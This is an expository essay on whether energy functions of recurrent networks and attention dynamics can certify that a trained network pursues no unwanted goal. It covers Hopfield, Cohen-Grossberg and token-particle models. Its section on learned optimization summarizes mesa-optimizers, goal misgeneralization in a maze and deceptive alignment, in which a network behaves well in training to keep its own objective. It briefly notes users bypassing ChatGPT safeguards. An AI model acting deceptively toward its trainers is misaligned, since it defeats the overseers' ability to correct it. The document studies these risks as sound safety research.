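# Whether energy functions of neural network dynamics can certify the absence of unwanted goal-directed behavior

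## The question, and what a certificate of absence would have to prove

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units that influence one another's activity through adjustable numbers called weights. In some networks, the units feed back into one another, so their activity continues to change after an input arrives. It may eventually settle into a steady pattern, repeat in a cycle or keep changing without repeating. For certain designs, mathematicians have found an energy function, a number that depends on the activity and the weights and never rises while the network runs. The name comes from physics, where friction reduces a moving body's energy until the body stops. The mathematics goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov and his 1892 thesis on the stability of motion.

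An energy function shows where the activity of a network can come to rest. The question is whether it can also prove that a trained network will not pursue an outcome its developers do not want. Tests cannot prove this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers can miss a serious failure. For example, OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only if the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the test. An inequality about an energy function, by contrast, covers every run in a region of states, including runs nobody has tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programs that aim at guarantees of this strength, and adds that a guarantee may cover only some modules of a system.

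A certificate is a mathematical object whose checked properties prove a stated claim about every run that starts in a stated region. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a network settles, that it avoids a specified set of states, and that it pursues no unwanted goal. Energy functions were made to prove the first. What else they can prove depends on exactly what their defining conditions imply.

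### A ball in a bowl

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, with the input, determines what the system does next. For a ball moving back and forth along one line in a round bowl, slowed by friction, the state is its position and velocity. For a network with feedback, it is usually the activity of all its units. A trajectory is the succession of states from a given start.

The ball at rest at the bottom is in a fixed point, a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. This fixed point is also an attractor, a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay close to. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the ball ends up at the bottom; a ball that starts beyond the rim rolls somewhere else. Without friction, the ball would roll from side to side forever, and systems that conserve their energy have no attractors, according to MathWorld's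 *Attractor*.

Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of course notes from MIT, works through the same motion for a pendulum with friction, whose weight follows a circular arc just as a ball sliding in a round bowl does. Let the weight have mass m and the rod length l, let θ be the angle from the lowest point and ω the angular velocity, and let g stand for gravity and b for the strength of the friction. The total energy is

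E = ½ml²ω² − mgl cos θ,

and differentiating it along the motion gives

dE/dt = −bω² ≤ 0.

We can use this result without solving the equation of motion. The energy never rises, cannot fall below −mgl, and stays constant only while the velocity is zero. On a slope, the velocity is zero only for an instant, because gravity sets the weight moving again. The weight can therefore stay at rest only at a fixed point.

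A Lyapunov function extends the argument to systems that have no physical energy. It is a function V of the state that never increases along any trajectory in a stated region, meaning that dV/dt ≤ 0 in continuous time, or V(next state) ≤ V(present state) in discrete time. V must also have a lower bound for the argument to work. A neural network's energy function is a Lyapunov function for the network's dynamics, usually written in terms of its weights.

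Confinement follows directly, because a trajectory that starts where V equals c cannot reach any state where V exceeds c, provided it stays in the region where the inequality holds. Proving that the system settles requires more than the bare conditions, since a constant function satisfies them for every system, including those that never settle. The usual tool is LaSalle's theorem, by which a bounded trajectory approaches the largest set of states that it could stay in forever without V changing. If V strictly falls everywhere except at fixed points, that set contains only fixed points, and the system settles.

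### What descent leaves open

If the bowl has two hollows, the energy still falls, and the ball comes to rest in one hollow or the other depending on how it started. The inequality alone does not determine which, or even guarantee that the system settles into a single resting state. *Approximation of solutions of parameter-dependent problems by residual neural networks* (2026) notes that when a system moves straight down the slope of its energy, its trajectory approaches the set of fixed points but need not approach any particular one. The known counterexamples are the "Mexican hat" functions in *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture* (2024), on which a descending trajectory keeps circling and has a whole circle as its limit. If the energy is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, bounded trajectories cannot behave this way.

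Without a further condition, V can also take any length of time to descend. If, for example, dV/dt ≤ −αV for some positive α, and the minimum value of V is zero, then V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). A metastable state is a configuration that lasts very long without being a true attractor. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports a proof that one simplified model of attention stays near such states for exponentially long times. A network that answers after a fixed number of steps may therefore answer while it is still in a metastable state.

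The value of V also does not indicate whether a resting state is any good. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes small looped networks trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. Looped networks apply the same layers repeatedly to their hidden state before they answer. The researchers trained them with four passes through the loop, then ran them for longer. The placement of a rescaling step, called normalization, determined the dynamics. Rescaling after each update kept the hidden state within bounds and let it settle, but into states that gave poor sums. Although the experiment used no energy function, it shows that settling implies little about what a network has computed.

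### Three dynamics in one system

A Lyapunov function belongs to one particular dynamics, and a modern AI system runs several at once.

Hidden activity under a fixed input is most like the ball in the bowl, because the network repeatedly updates its hidden state by one unchanging rule. Recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, work this way. Looped transformers are a newer example. A transformer, the design behind most language models, represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its attention layers update each vector with a weighted mixture of the others. *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines the looped kind as one that gets part or all of its depth by repeating shared layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that such models often reach a fixed point, in the sense that the state after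 each block in the loop tends toward its own resting value and the computation repeats the same cycle on every pass. Some designers now aim for this behavior, and *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes one model that stops computing when it has converged to a fixed point and another that learns attractors whose resting states correspond to solutions.

Token vectors also move as they pass through the layers of an ordinary transformer, which has no loop. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) treats the tokens as interacting particles and layer depth as time. The comparison with the ball is weaker here for two reasons. First, each layer has its own weights, so the rule of motion changes at every step, and a function that falls under one layer's rule may rise under the next. Second, the motion stops after the last layer, and a typical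 transformer has only 10 to 100 layers. Farid therefore replaces notions such as the attractor, which concern unlimited time, with finite-time versions.

A model also forms a loop with its environment. A language model adds a token to the text and then reads the longer text; an agent acts, and its next observation depends on what it did. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes horizontal trajectories, which run across generated tokens, from vertical ones, which run across layers. When a model generates text, the state of the loop is the whole text so far. This state grows with every step and never returns to an earlier value, so Farid interprets claims about attractors in the loop as claims about the most recent tokens only. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies the whole loop and describes claims about basins as more fragile there than in systems whose state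 transitions researchers can specify directly.

One dynamical process can run inside another. In *Looped Actor* (2026), an agent that learns from rewards receives an observation, updates its hidden state toward a fixed point, and acts, then repeats these steps after the environment changes. An energy function for the inner process would prove that the computation behind each action settles. It would not limit the sequence of actions, just as a chess program can finish every calculation and still pursue checkmate over forty moves, because the map from observations to fixed points could encode almost any strategy.

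Training, which changes the weights themselves, is a fourth dynamics and lies outside the question.

### Why look for optimization inside a network

"Goal-directed" has at least three readings:

- A system converges on an outcome despite disturbances, the reading in Flint's *The ground of optimization*.
- Its behavior is optimal for some objective, as in the picture of an agent as a maximizer of utility that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, takes from economics.
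- It searches internally over options and picks those that score well.

The ball in the bowl counts as an optimizing system if optimization means convergence, but not if it means search. Much of the dispute over what an energy function can certify depends on that difference. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

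The reading of goal-directed behavior as search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which also gives the main reason to look for optimization inside a trained model. Training is a search in which an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network scores well on some objective. The resulting network is often not an optimizer, just as a bottle cap doesn't search for anything even though a designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle. But training could also produce a network that runs its own search, predicting the results of possible plans and selecting among them. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

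Why would training produce one? A small model in the paper gives the intuition. Suppose training can spend a total effort P, and the environment contains N kinds of task that each need a different strategy. Let x be the effort that the finished network itself spends on whichever task it meets, and f(x) the training effort needed to build a network capable of that. The rest of the training effort has to spread over all the tasks, so each task benefits from

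(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the share that comes from training shrinks, but the network's own contribution x does not. Varied environments therefore favor networks that search. On this account, several other conditions also favor them, including a preference for compact solutions and the ability to store intermediate results, which recurrent networks have. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it rests on strong assumptions, notably that the effort needed to build a network that searches hardly depends on how varied the tasks are.

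"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two dangers. A system might optimize although nobody intended it to, and so take extreme actions, or it might optimize for the wrong thing. As an example of the second, the paper imagines an agent rewarded in training for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might competently head for the red objects. In the worst case, a network with its own objective would behave well during training to keep that objective, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

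In 2019 all this was mostly conjecture. According to the paper, existing systems produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers, and the conditions under which they might appear were poorly understood. Since then, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has described, part by part, how a recurrent network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban plans its moves. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the concern for any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models trained to predict the next word.

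Behavior alone cannot settle whether a network is such an optimizer, because this definition depends on the network's internal algorithm. Behavior also doesn't reveal the goal, since, as Levine notes, the same behavior is compatible with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. An energy function is interesting here because it follows from the weights and the update rule and doesn't have to be inferred from samples of behavior. But a network that descends an energy function is already reducing a quantity, which on some definitions makes it an optimizer.

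### Four requirements

Dalrymple and colleagues build a safety guarantee from a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that supplies a proof others can audit. For an energy function, this means that a certificate of absence needs a valid function, a region of states that the function covers, the inputs and environments that it allows, and a forbidden set that captures the unwanted goal.

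Validity means that the inequality holds for the network as it runs. A proof for continuous time may fail on a computer, which updates the network in discrete steps. For example, if a quantity u decays at the rate λu in continuous time, its energy ½u² always falls. With steps of size η, the rule becomes u → (1 − ηλ)u, and once ηλ exceeds 2, each step overshoots zero so far that the energy rises. Checking a sample of states is not enough to show validity, because the inequality must hold for all of them. A failed search for a valid function is no evidence that the network has a goal.

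The region matters because many functions decrease only in part of the state space. Tedrake gives the example dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = ½x². Its derivative, dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, is negative for x between −1 and 1, except at zero, and positive outside that interval. The system returns to zero if it starts at 0.9 but diverges if it starts at 1.1. A certificate for this system is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that it starts between −1 and 1.

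Inputs and environments change the landscape on which the state moves. If the cubic term in Tedrake's example has an uncertain coefficient of up to 3/2, the safe interval shrinks to about 0.82 on either side of zero. A constant push of unknown size, up to 1/4 in either direction, moves the resting point, but the same function still proves that a state within about 0.82 of zero stays within that range. Both results require a bound on the disturbance. For a language model, the disturbance is whatever text arrives next, and its author may be looking for the text that does the most harm. A proof based on an energy function for one fixed input does not cover the next input.

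The forbidden set contains the states that the certificate has to show the system never enters, or never settles in. These claims differ because a system can pass through a state without settling there. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, discusses a rule that sends each angle θ on a circle to θ + 1 − cos θ. Every starting point ends up at angle zero, yet a point just past zero first travels all the way around. Proving that this system settles at zero would not rule out harm on the far side of the circle. To rule out entry, engineers use a barrier function, which is positive on every forbidden state and never increases along a trajectory. A trajectory that starts where the function is negative can then never enter the forbidden set. A network's energy function can serve as a barrier only against forbidden states with higher energy than the starting state. A harmful resting state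 typically has lower energy than the starting state and lies at the bottom of its own basin, so excluding it requires knowing where that basin ends.

For a car or a walking robot, the forbidden set (collisions or falls) is easy to name, and engineers have certified some neural network controllers on that basis. An unwanted goal is much harder to define as a set of states. In the maze, walking toward a patch of red was right during training, when the patch was a door, and is wrong once the doors are blue. If the agent sees only the patch ahead of it, the input and the hidden activity can be identical in both cases. No set of hidden states then separates the wanted behavior from the unwanted, and the network's energy is the same in both mazes. The forbidden set would have to include the positions and colors of the doors, which are part of the maze's state, not the network's.

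## Theorems on recurrent networks: when an energy function exists

A certificate requires a valid energy function, and for one class of recurrent networks a simple formula gives one. The main condition is symmetry, meaning that any two units must influence each other with equal weight.

### Hopfield's binary network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that recalls a whole memory from a fragment, such as a full journal reference from one author's name and the year. Each memory is a resting state of the network. The fragment is a starting state in that memory's basin of attraction, so the network settles into the full memory.

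Each unit i is either off (sᵢ = 0) or on (sᵢ = 1). Let wᵢⱼ be the weight with which unit j influences unit i, and let Iᵢ be the bias of unit i, a constant that combines its threshold with any fixed external input. The total input to the unit is

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + Iᵢ.

Units take turns at random times. On its turn, a unit switches on if its input is positive, switches off if its input is negative, and stays as it is if its input is zero. Hopfield's theorem assumes that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ for every pair and that no unit has a connection to itself. The energy, in the general form that Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, gave two years later, is

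E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ Iᵢ sᵢ.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that only unit k changes, by Δsₖ = +1 or −1. All terms without sₖ cancel, which leaves ΔE = −Δsₖ [½ Σⱼ (wₖⱼ + wⱼₖ) sⱼ + Iₖ].
2. Because the weights are symmetric, the bracket equals hₖ, so ΔE = −hₖ Δsₖ.
3. A unit switches on only if hₖ is positive and off only if hₖ is negative. The product hₖ Δsₖ is therefore positive, and every flip lowers the energy.
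4. A network of N units has only 2ᴺ states, and it can never return to a state it has left, because the energy there is higher. The flips must therefore stop. If every unit keeps getting turns, they stop in a state where no single flip would lower the energy, which is a local minimum.

Symmetry makes the bracket equal hₖ. The energy depends on the average of the two weights between a pair of units, while each unit responds only to its incoming weight. If the two weights differ, a unit can update according to its input and still raise the energy. Updating one unit at a time matters because changing units j and k together would change the energy by an additional −wⱼₖ Δsⱼ Δsₖ, a term in neither unit's input. Self-connections cause a similar problem. For example, a unit with a bias of 1 and a weight of −2 onto itself switches on and off forever.

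The proof gives no useful limit on how long settling takes. *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating* (Goles and Martinez, 1989) constructs symmetric networks of n units that need at least 2^(n/6) steps to settle when one unit updates at a time. For 300 units, that is more than a quadrillion steps, although the network is certain to settle eventually.

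### Continuous activity and the Cohen-Grossberg theorem

Real neurons and electronic amplifiers respond gradually, so Hopfield's 1984 paper replaced the on-off units with continuous ones. Each unit has an internal voltage uᵢ and an output Vᵢ = gᵢ(uᵢ), where gᵢ is an increasing S-shaped curve. With capacitance Cᵢ and resistance Rᵢ, the voltage follows

Cᵢ duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Vⱼ − uᵢ/Rᵢ + Iᵢ.

The energy gains one term, which accounts for the leak of voltage through the resistance:

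E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ − Σᵢ Iᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ (1/Rᵢ) ∫₀^Vᵢ gᵢ⁻¹(v) dv.

If the weights are symmetric, the derivative of E with respect to Vᵢ is −Cᵢ duᵢ/dt, and the chain rule gives

dE/dt = −Σᵢ Cᵢ gᵢ′(uᵢ) (duᵢ/dt)² ≤ 0.

The terms in the energy's rate of change are all zero only when every voltage has stopped changing. All the units now change at once, but the energy still decreases because the product of two units' changes is negligible over a very short time. Self-connections don't prevent the decrease, for the same reason. When the response curves are very steep, the resting states match those of the binary network. Hopfield showed that as the curves flatten, these states disappear one by one until only one remains.

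Cohen and Grossberg (1983) had already proved a more general theorem, which also covers models of competing species in ecology. It applies to systems of the form

dxᵢ/dt = rᵢ(xᵢ) [fᵢ(xᵢ) − Σₖ cᵢₖ gₖ(xₖ)],

where xᵢ is the activity of unit i, rᵢ scales its rate of change, fᵢ describes how it would behave alone, and gₖ is the signal that unit k sends to the others. The theorem has these conditions:

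- The coefficients are symmetric and never negative, so the units inhibit one another.
- Each rᵢ is continuous, and positive whenever xᵢ is positive. Each fᵢ is continuous for positive xᵢ.
- Each gₖ is differentiable, never negative and never decreasing.
- At high activity, fᵢ(xᵢ) − cᵢᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) stays below some negative number, which keeps the activity bounded.
- Near zero activity, either fᵢ grows without limit, or fᵢ stays finite and the integral of 1/rᵢ down to zero is infinite. Either way, an activity that starts positive stays positive.

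The Lyapunov function is

V = −Σᵢ ∫₀^xᵢ fᵢ(y) gᵢ′(y) dy + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ gⱼ(xⱼ) gₖ(xₖ),

and its rate of change is

dV/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢ) gᵢ′(xᵢ) [fᵢ(xᵢ) − Σₖ cᵢₖ gₖ(xₖ)]² ≤ 0.

If every gₖ strictly increases, LaSalle's theorem implies that every trajectory that starts with positive activities approaches the set of fixed points. For signals with a threshold, below which gₖ is zero, Cohen and Grossberg proved that each trajectory converges to a single fixed point for almost all choices of the coefficients, under the extra conditions that the functions are smooth and no fᵢ is constant over an interval. In *Convergent Activation Dynamics in Continuous Time Networks*, Hirsch (1989) restates the theorem without the restriction to inhibition, assuming that activity stays bounded, and treats Hopfield's continuous network as a special case.

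Cohen and Grossberg wanted a guarantee of stability that would still hold after learning changed the weights, a property they called absolute stability. This is attractive for certification because developers would not need a new proof after each round of training, as long as training preserved the theorem's conditions. But the theorem holds for every permitted choice of weights, including those of a network trained toward an unwanted outcome. Distinguishing that network from an acceptable one requires examining the particular minima of their energy functions.

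### Two plans and a penalty

Two binary units are enough to show what the minima can and cannot prove. Let unit a stand for a plan worth 3 and unit b for a plan worth 2. The plans exclude each other, so choosing both carries a penalty of 4. The energy is

E = −3a − 2b + 4ab.

In Hopfield's notation, the biases are 3 and 2 and the weight is −4 in both directions, so unit a receives 3 − 4b and unit b receives 2 − 4a. The table also shows the same network with plan b worth 5.

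| State (a, b) | Energy, b worth 2 | Possible flips | Energy, b worth 5 | Possible flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | a on, or b on | 0 | a on, or b on |
| (1, 0) | −3 | none | −3 | b on |
| (0, 1) | −2 | none | −5 | none |
| (1, 1) | −1 | a off, or b off | −4 | a off |

When b is worth 2, the resting states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). From (0, 0), the unit that updates first determines which plan the network settles on. If b updates first, the network stays at (0, 1), the worse plan, because changing either unit would raise the energy.

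The energy function does show that the network cannot cycle or rest with both plans chosen. The network also cannot enter (1, 1) from another state, since both neighboring states have lower energy. The exclusion of (1, 1) depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, (1, 1) would be the only resting state. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) describes the same problem in networks built to plan a traveling salesperson's route, where penalties discourage visiting two cities at once. If the penalties are too weak, invalid routes have the lowest energy.

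When the value of b rises to 5, the convergence proof still holds because it doesn't use the values, but the preferred plan changes. Only (0, 1) is now a resting state. A network that starts at (1, 0) turns b on, which puts it in (1, 1), and then turns a off. The network still never settles with both plans chosen, but it can now enter that state.

Suppose the developers do not want plan b. The energies would be the same if they wanted it, but someone who knows that unit b stands for this plan can still use the formula to check whether it is ruled out. For example, if the bias of b were −1, its input would be −1 − 4a, which is negative in every state, so no resting state could include plan b. That would certify the plan's absence, but the certificate depends on knowing what unit b stands for as much as on the mathematics. A trained network comes without labels, and it may spread one plan over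 many units.

### Unequal influence

Now let the two units influence each other differently. Give a a bias of 3 and b a bias of −2, and let b act on a with weight −4 while a acts on b with weight +4. Unit a receives 3 − 4b, and unit b receives −2 + 4a. If the units take turns, starting with a, the network runs through all four states:

(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (0, 0).

In each state only one unit would change if updated, so a random order of updates produces the same cycle, and the network has no resting state. No function of the state can fall at every flip, because four flips return the network to its starting state, where the function must have its starting value. Hopfield's formula gives E = −3a + 2b for this network, because the opposite weights cancel. Around the cycle, E falls by 3, rises by 2, rises by 3 and falls by 2.

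Conversely, if no sequence of flips in a binary network ever returns to its start, then the length of the longest sequence of flips from the current state falls at every flip, so it is a strict energy function. A binary network therefore has a strict energy function exactly when it never cycles. Any conclusion stronger than the absence of cycles must come from the particular values of the function.

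Symmetric weights are sufficient for a network to settle, but not necessary. For example, multiplying a unit's bias and all its incoming weights by the same positive number can make a symmetric network asymmetric, but it never changes what the unit does. Grossberg also proved convergence for a class of competitive networks, although Hirsch reports that nobody knew a Lyapunov function for them. But *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) notes that arbitrary weights allow arbitrarily complex dynamics. According to Hirsch, there is no general method for constructing Lyapunov functions or for recognizing which systems have one.

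Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights. For a typical set of weights, 50 random starts all led to the same two or three end states. Some networks fell into simple cycles, and others wandered chaotically near one state. When the two weights between each pair of units are independent and random, the energy change at each flip is the sum of an always-negative part and a random part that averages zero. Such a network therefore behaves roughly like a symmetric one with added noise. Hopfield concluded in 1984 that approximate symmetry would be good enough in practice.

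Cohen and Grossberg give a counterexample with three competitors, in which

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁ − αx₂ − βx₃),

and the other two equations follow by rotating the indices. If β > 1 > α and α + β > 2, almost every trajectory with positive activities oscillates forever. The values α = 0.99 and β = 1.02 satisfy these conditions, so the coefficients can be almost symmetric. Hopfield's evidence concerns typical networks, whereas a certificate has to cover the one network in use. Unless the designers build exact symmetry into the weights, the theorem doesn't apply. Even symmetric networks can oscillate if the signals between units arrive too slowly, as Cohen and Grossberg also point out.

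### Updating every unit at once

Software usually computes the new values of all units together, in one matrix multiplication. If the original two-plan network, with b worth 2, starts at (0, 0) under this rule, both inputs are positive, so both units switch on. At (1, 1), both inputs are negative, so both switch off. The network alternates between these states forever, although its weights are symmetric. One-at-a-time updates could never have taken it to (1, 1), the state with both plans chosen.

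Simultaneous updates have a Lyapunov function of their own. Coolen (2000), in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*, gives it for symmetric networks whose units take the values −1 and +1:

L = −Σᵢ |hᵢ| − Σᵢ Iᵢ sᵢ.

From time t to time t + 1, L changes by

−Σᵢ |hᵢ(t+1)| [1 − sᵢ(t+2) sᵢ(t)].

The bracket is 0 if unit i has the same value at times t and t + 2; otherwise it is 2. L therefore falls until every unit repeats its value from two steps earlier, so the network ends in a fixed point or a cycle of two states. *On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* (1990) also lists the case where the two weights between each pair of units are equal in size and opposite in sign. Simultaneous updates then lead to a cycle of four states. The cycling network above has such weights and runs through the same four states when both units update together.

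In *Dynamics of Discrete Time, Continuous State Hopfield Networks*, Koiran (1994) extended the results for symmetric networks to continuous units that update in discrete steps. Under mild conditions, the network converges to a fixed point if its units update one at a time, and to a fixed point or a two-cycle if they update simultaneously. Certifying a network with simultaneous updates would therefore require checking both states of every possible two-cycle against the forbidden set.

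### Resting states that nobody chose

A network can also settle into a state its designer did not intend. To store a set of memories, Hopfield computed each weight by adding 1 for every memory in which the two units it connects agree and subtracting 1 for every memory in which they differ. This makes the weights symmetric and, if there are only a few memories, usually makes each memory a minimum of the energy. It also creates other minima, called spurious minima.

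Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) write in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* that the most common kind of spurious state is a mixture of an odd number of memories. For example, a mixture of three random memories gives each unit the value it has in at least two of them. In a large network, this mixture agrees with each memory on about three quarters of the units. Dehghani calculates its energy as about −3N/8 in a network of N units, compared with −N/2 for a pure memory. The mixture has higher energy but can still be a local minimum, in which case a network that reaches it stays there.

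Hopfield measured how often this happens in networks of 30 units that each stored five memories. The rule also makes the opposite of each memory stable, so he counted ten intended states. From random starts, about 85% of runs ended in one of these states and 5% ended very close to one. The other 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Recall breaks down with more memories. In networks of 100 units with 15 memories, about half of the memories were still stable to within a few errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states. Later work put the limit for large networks at about 0.138 random memories per unit. Dehghani notes that beyond this limit the energy landscape still has many minima, but they no longer correspond reliably to the memories. Later designs hold far more patterns, and the update rule of one matches a step of attention in a transformer.

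These networks are an unusually favorable case because the designer computed every weight from a list of approved states. Even so, a tenth of the runs ended in meaningless states, and the convergence proof applies equally to those runs and the successful ones. To certify that a network settles only in approved states, we would need to find all its energy minima or rule out the bad ones some other way, which can be very hard in large networks.

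### Inputs that change during the run

A new external input changes the biases, and its effect can outlast the input. Suppose the two-plan network, updating one unit at a time, rests at (1, 0) with the value of b at 2. If an input raises that value to 5, the network moves through (1, 1) to (0, 1). When the value returns to 2, (0, 1) is still a resting state, so the network keeps the new plan even though the input is back to what it was at the beginning. The energy fell from −3 to −5 as the network moved, then jumped to −2 when the value of b returned to 2, without any unit changing.

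Another input that raised the value of a to 7 would send the network back to (1, 0). Someone could keep it switching between plans indefinitely by alternating the two inputs, even though it would settle under either input alone.

Hirsch describes the same effect in continuous networks. A first input leads the network to one resting state, and a second input moves it from there to another. When the first input returns, the network may settle in a third resting state. Hirsch compares such a network to "a rather unreliable finite state automaton". A finite state automaton is a machine that moves among a limited number of states according to its inputs. A certificate would then have to cover sequences of inputs as well as single inputs.

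Designers can avoid this dependence on history by resetting the activity before each new input. They can also build a network that has only one resting state for each input and always reaches it, but such a network cannot hold several memories under one input.

Hirsch proves that a bounded network with a strict Lyapunov function and isolated fixed points stays close to a fixed point in the long run, even under disturbances of any kind, provided they are sufficiently small. If the network starts in the basin of a stable fixed point, it ends up near that one. The theorem does not cover a change in input that removes a fixed point, as the rise from 2 to 5 does.

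## Theorems on attention: token dynamics that descend an energy

Hopfield's theorem assumes fixed, symmetric weights between units. In a transformer, the weights between tokens depend on the text and change from layer to layer, so the theorem does not apply. Under strong assumptions, attention has its own energy functions. They come from either treating a single attention step as recall from memory or treating all the tokens as particles moving through the layers.

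### What attention computes

In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too large", a reader needs to connect "it" with "trophy". Attention lets a transformer make such connections by moving information from one token's vector to another's. Learned matrices Q, K and V turn each vector x into a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. Token i compares its query with the key of each token j by taking their inner product, written with a dot, which is large when two long vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

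aᵢⱼ = exp(β Qxᵢ·Kxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β Qxᵢ·Kxₖ).

The layer adds the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Vxⱼ to xᵢ. The number β sets how selective attention is. At β = 0 every token gets equal weight, and at large β nearly all the weight goes to the best match.

Real layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. They also rescale the vectors to control their length, and pass each token separately through a small network called a feed-forward block. Models that generate text add causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

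### One attention step as recall

Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, described a Hopfield network whose update rule has the same form as attention. The network stores patterns x₁, …, x_N, which are vectors of real numbers, and its state ξ is another such vector. Its energy, up to a constant, is

E(ξ) = ½|ξ|² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ),

and each update replaces ξ by a weighted average of the patterns,

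ξ′ = Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(β xᵢ·ξ).

The energy never rises, for the following reason. The function (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent at the present state, and the slope of that tangent is exactly ξ′. Putting the tangent in place of the function gives an upper bound on E that is exact at ξ and lowest at ξ′. Comparing the bound at the two points gives

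E(ξ′) ≤ E(ξ) − ½|ξ′ − ξ|².

This holds for whole steps, so the theorem applies directly to the computation as it is run. Instead of the symmetry that Hopfield's network required, the theorem requires the network to average the same patterns that determine the weights.

A network with two stored patterns, the numbers +1 and −1, updates its state ξ by the rule ξ′ = tanh(βξ). With β = 2, a state that starts at 0.1 climbs to about 0.96, close to the stored +1. With β = 1 or less, every starting state moves toward 0, the average of the two patterns. The energy falls in both cases, but the network recalls a stored pattern only in the first.

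The update becomes attention when the state is a token's query and the stored patterns are the keys. One update averages the keys using the attention weights, and the value matrix transforms the result. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the number of patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the patterns' dimension, and that one update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well separated.

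The energy applies to a single query that updates repeatedly while the patterns stay fixed. In a transformer, each layer makes only one update. The patterns are the other tokens, which update at the same time, and the next layer has different weight matrices and therefore a different energy function.

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Energy Transformer* by deriving the network from an energy function. Their energy adds an attention term over all tokens to a Hopfield term that replaces the feed-forward block, and one block with fixed weights repeatedly updates every token by gradient descent on the energy. This restricts the design. Each token's update must depend on the tokens that attend to it as well as those it attends to, because both affect the energy. There is no free value matrix, and the Hopfield term uses the same weights for input and output. Hoover and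 colleagues trained such networks to fill in missing parts of images and to find anomalies in graphs. Tomihari and Karakida later relaxed the conditions for an energy and tested how those conditions affect accuracy.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), followed all the tokens at once. In their model, depth is time, and rescaling keeps every token vector at length 1, so the tokens move on the surface of a sphere. The basic version makes several assumptions:

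- All layers share the same weights, and Q, K and V are all the identity matrix, so each token moves toward the tokens it already resembles.
- There is one head and no feed-forward block.
- Every token attends to every other, including later ones.
- The layers form a continuum, so tokens glide instead of jumping.

With Zᵢ = Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ), the equation of motion is

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ [ (1/Zᵢ) Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ ],

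where Pᵢ removes the part of the pull that points along xᵢ and would move the token off the sphere. The energy is

E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ).

It is lowest when all the tokens coincide. Each pair of tokens appears in the sum twice, once in each order, so the slope of E with respect to xᵢ is −2β Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ. Apart from a positive factor, this is the pull on token i with its sign reversed. The chain rule then gives

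dE/dt = −2β Σᵢ Zᵢ |dxᵢ/dt|² ≤ 0.

As with Hopfield networks, the calculation depends on symmetry, here the fact that xᵢ·xⱼ equals xⱼ·xᵢ. It also works for other weights if QᵀK is symmetric and V is a positive multiple of it, but ordinary training enforces neither condition.

*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026), a survey of this research, states the main theorem that in three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0 and almost every starting position, all the tokens converge to a single point. The proof has three parts. The energy is analytic, so each trajectory approaches one resting configuration and cannot circle forever as on the "Mexican hat". Every resting configuration other than a single point has a direction in which the energy still falls. Finally, the starting positions that lead to those other configurations have total probability zero. A later proof covers the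 circle.

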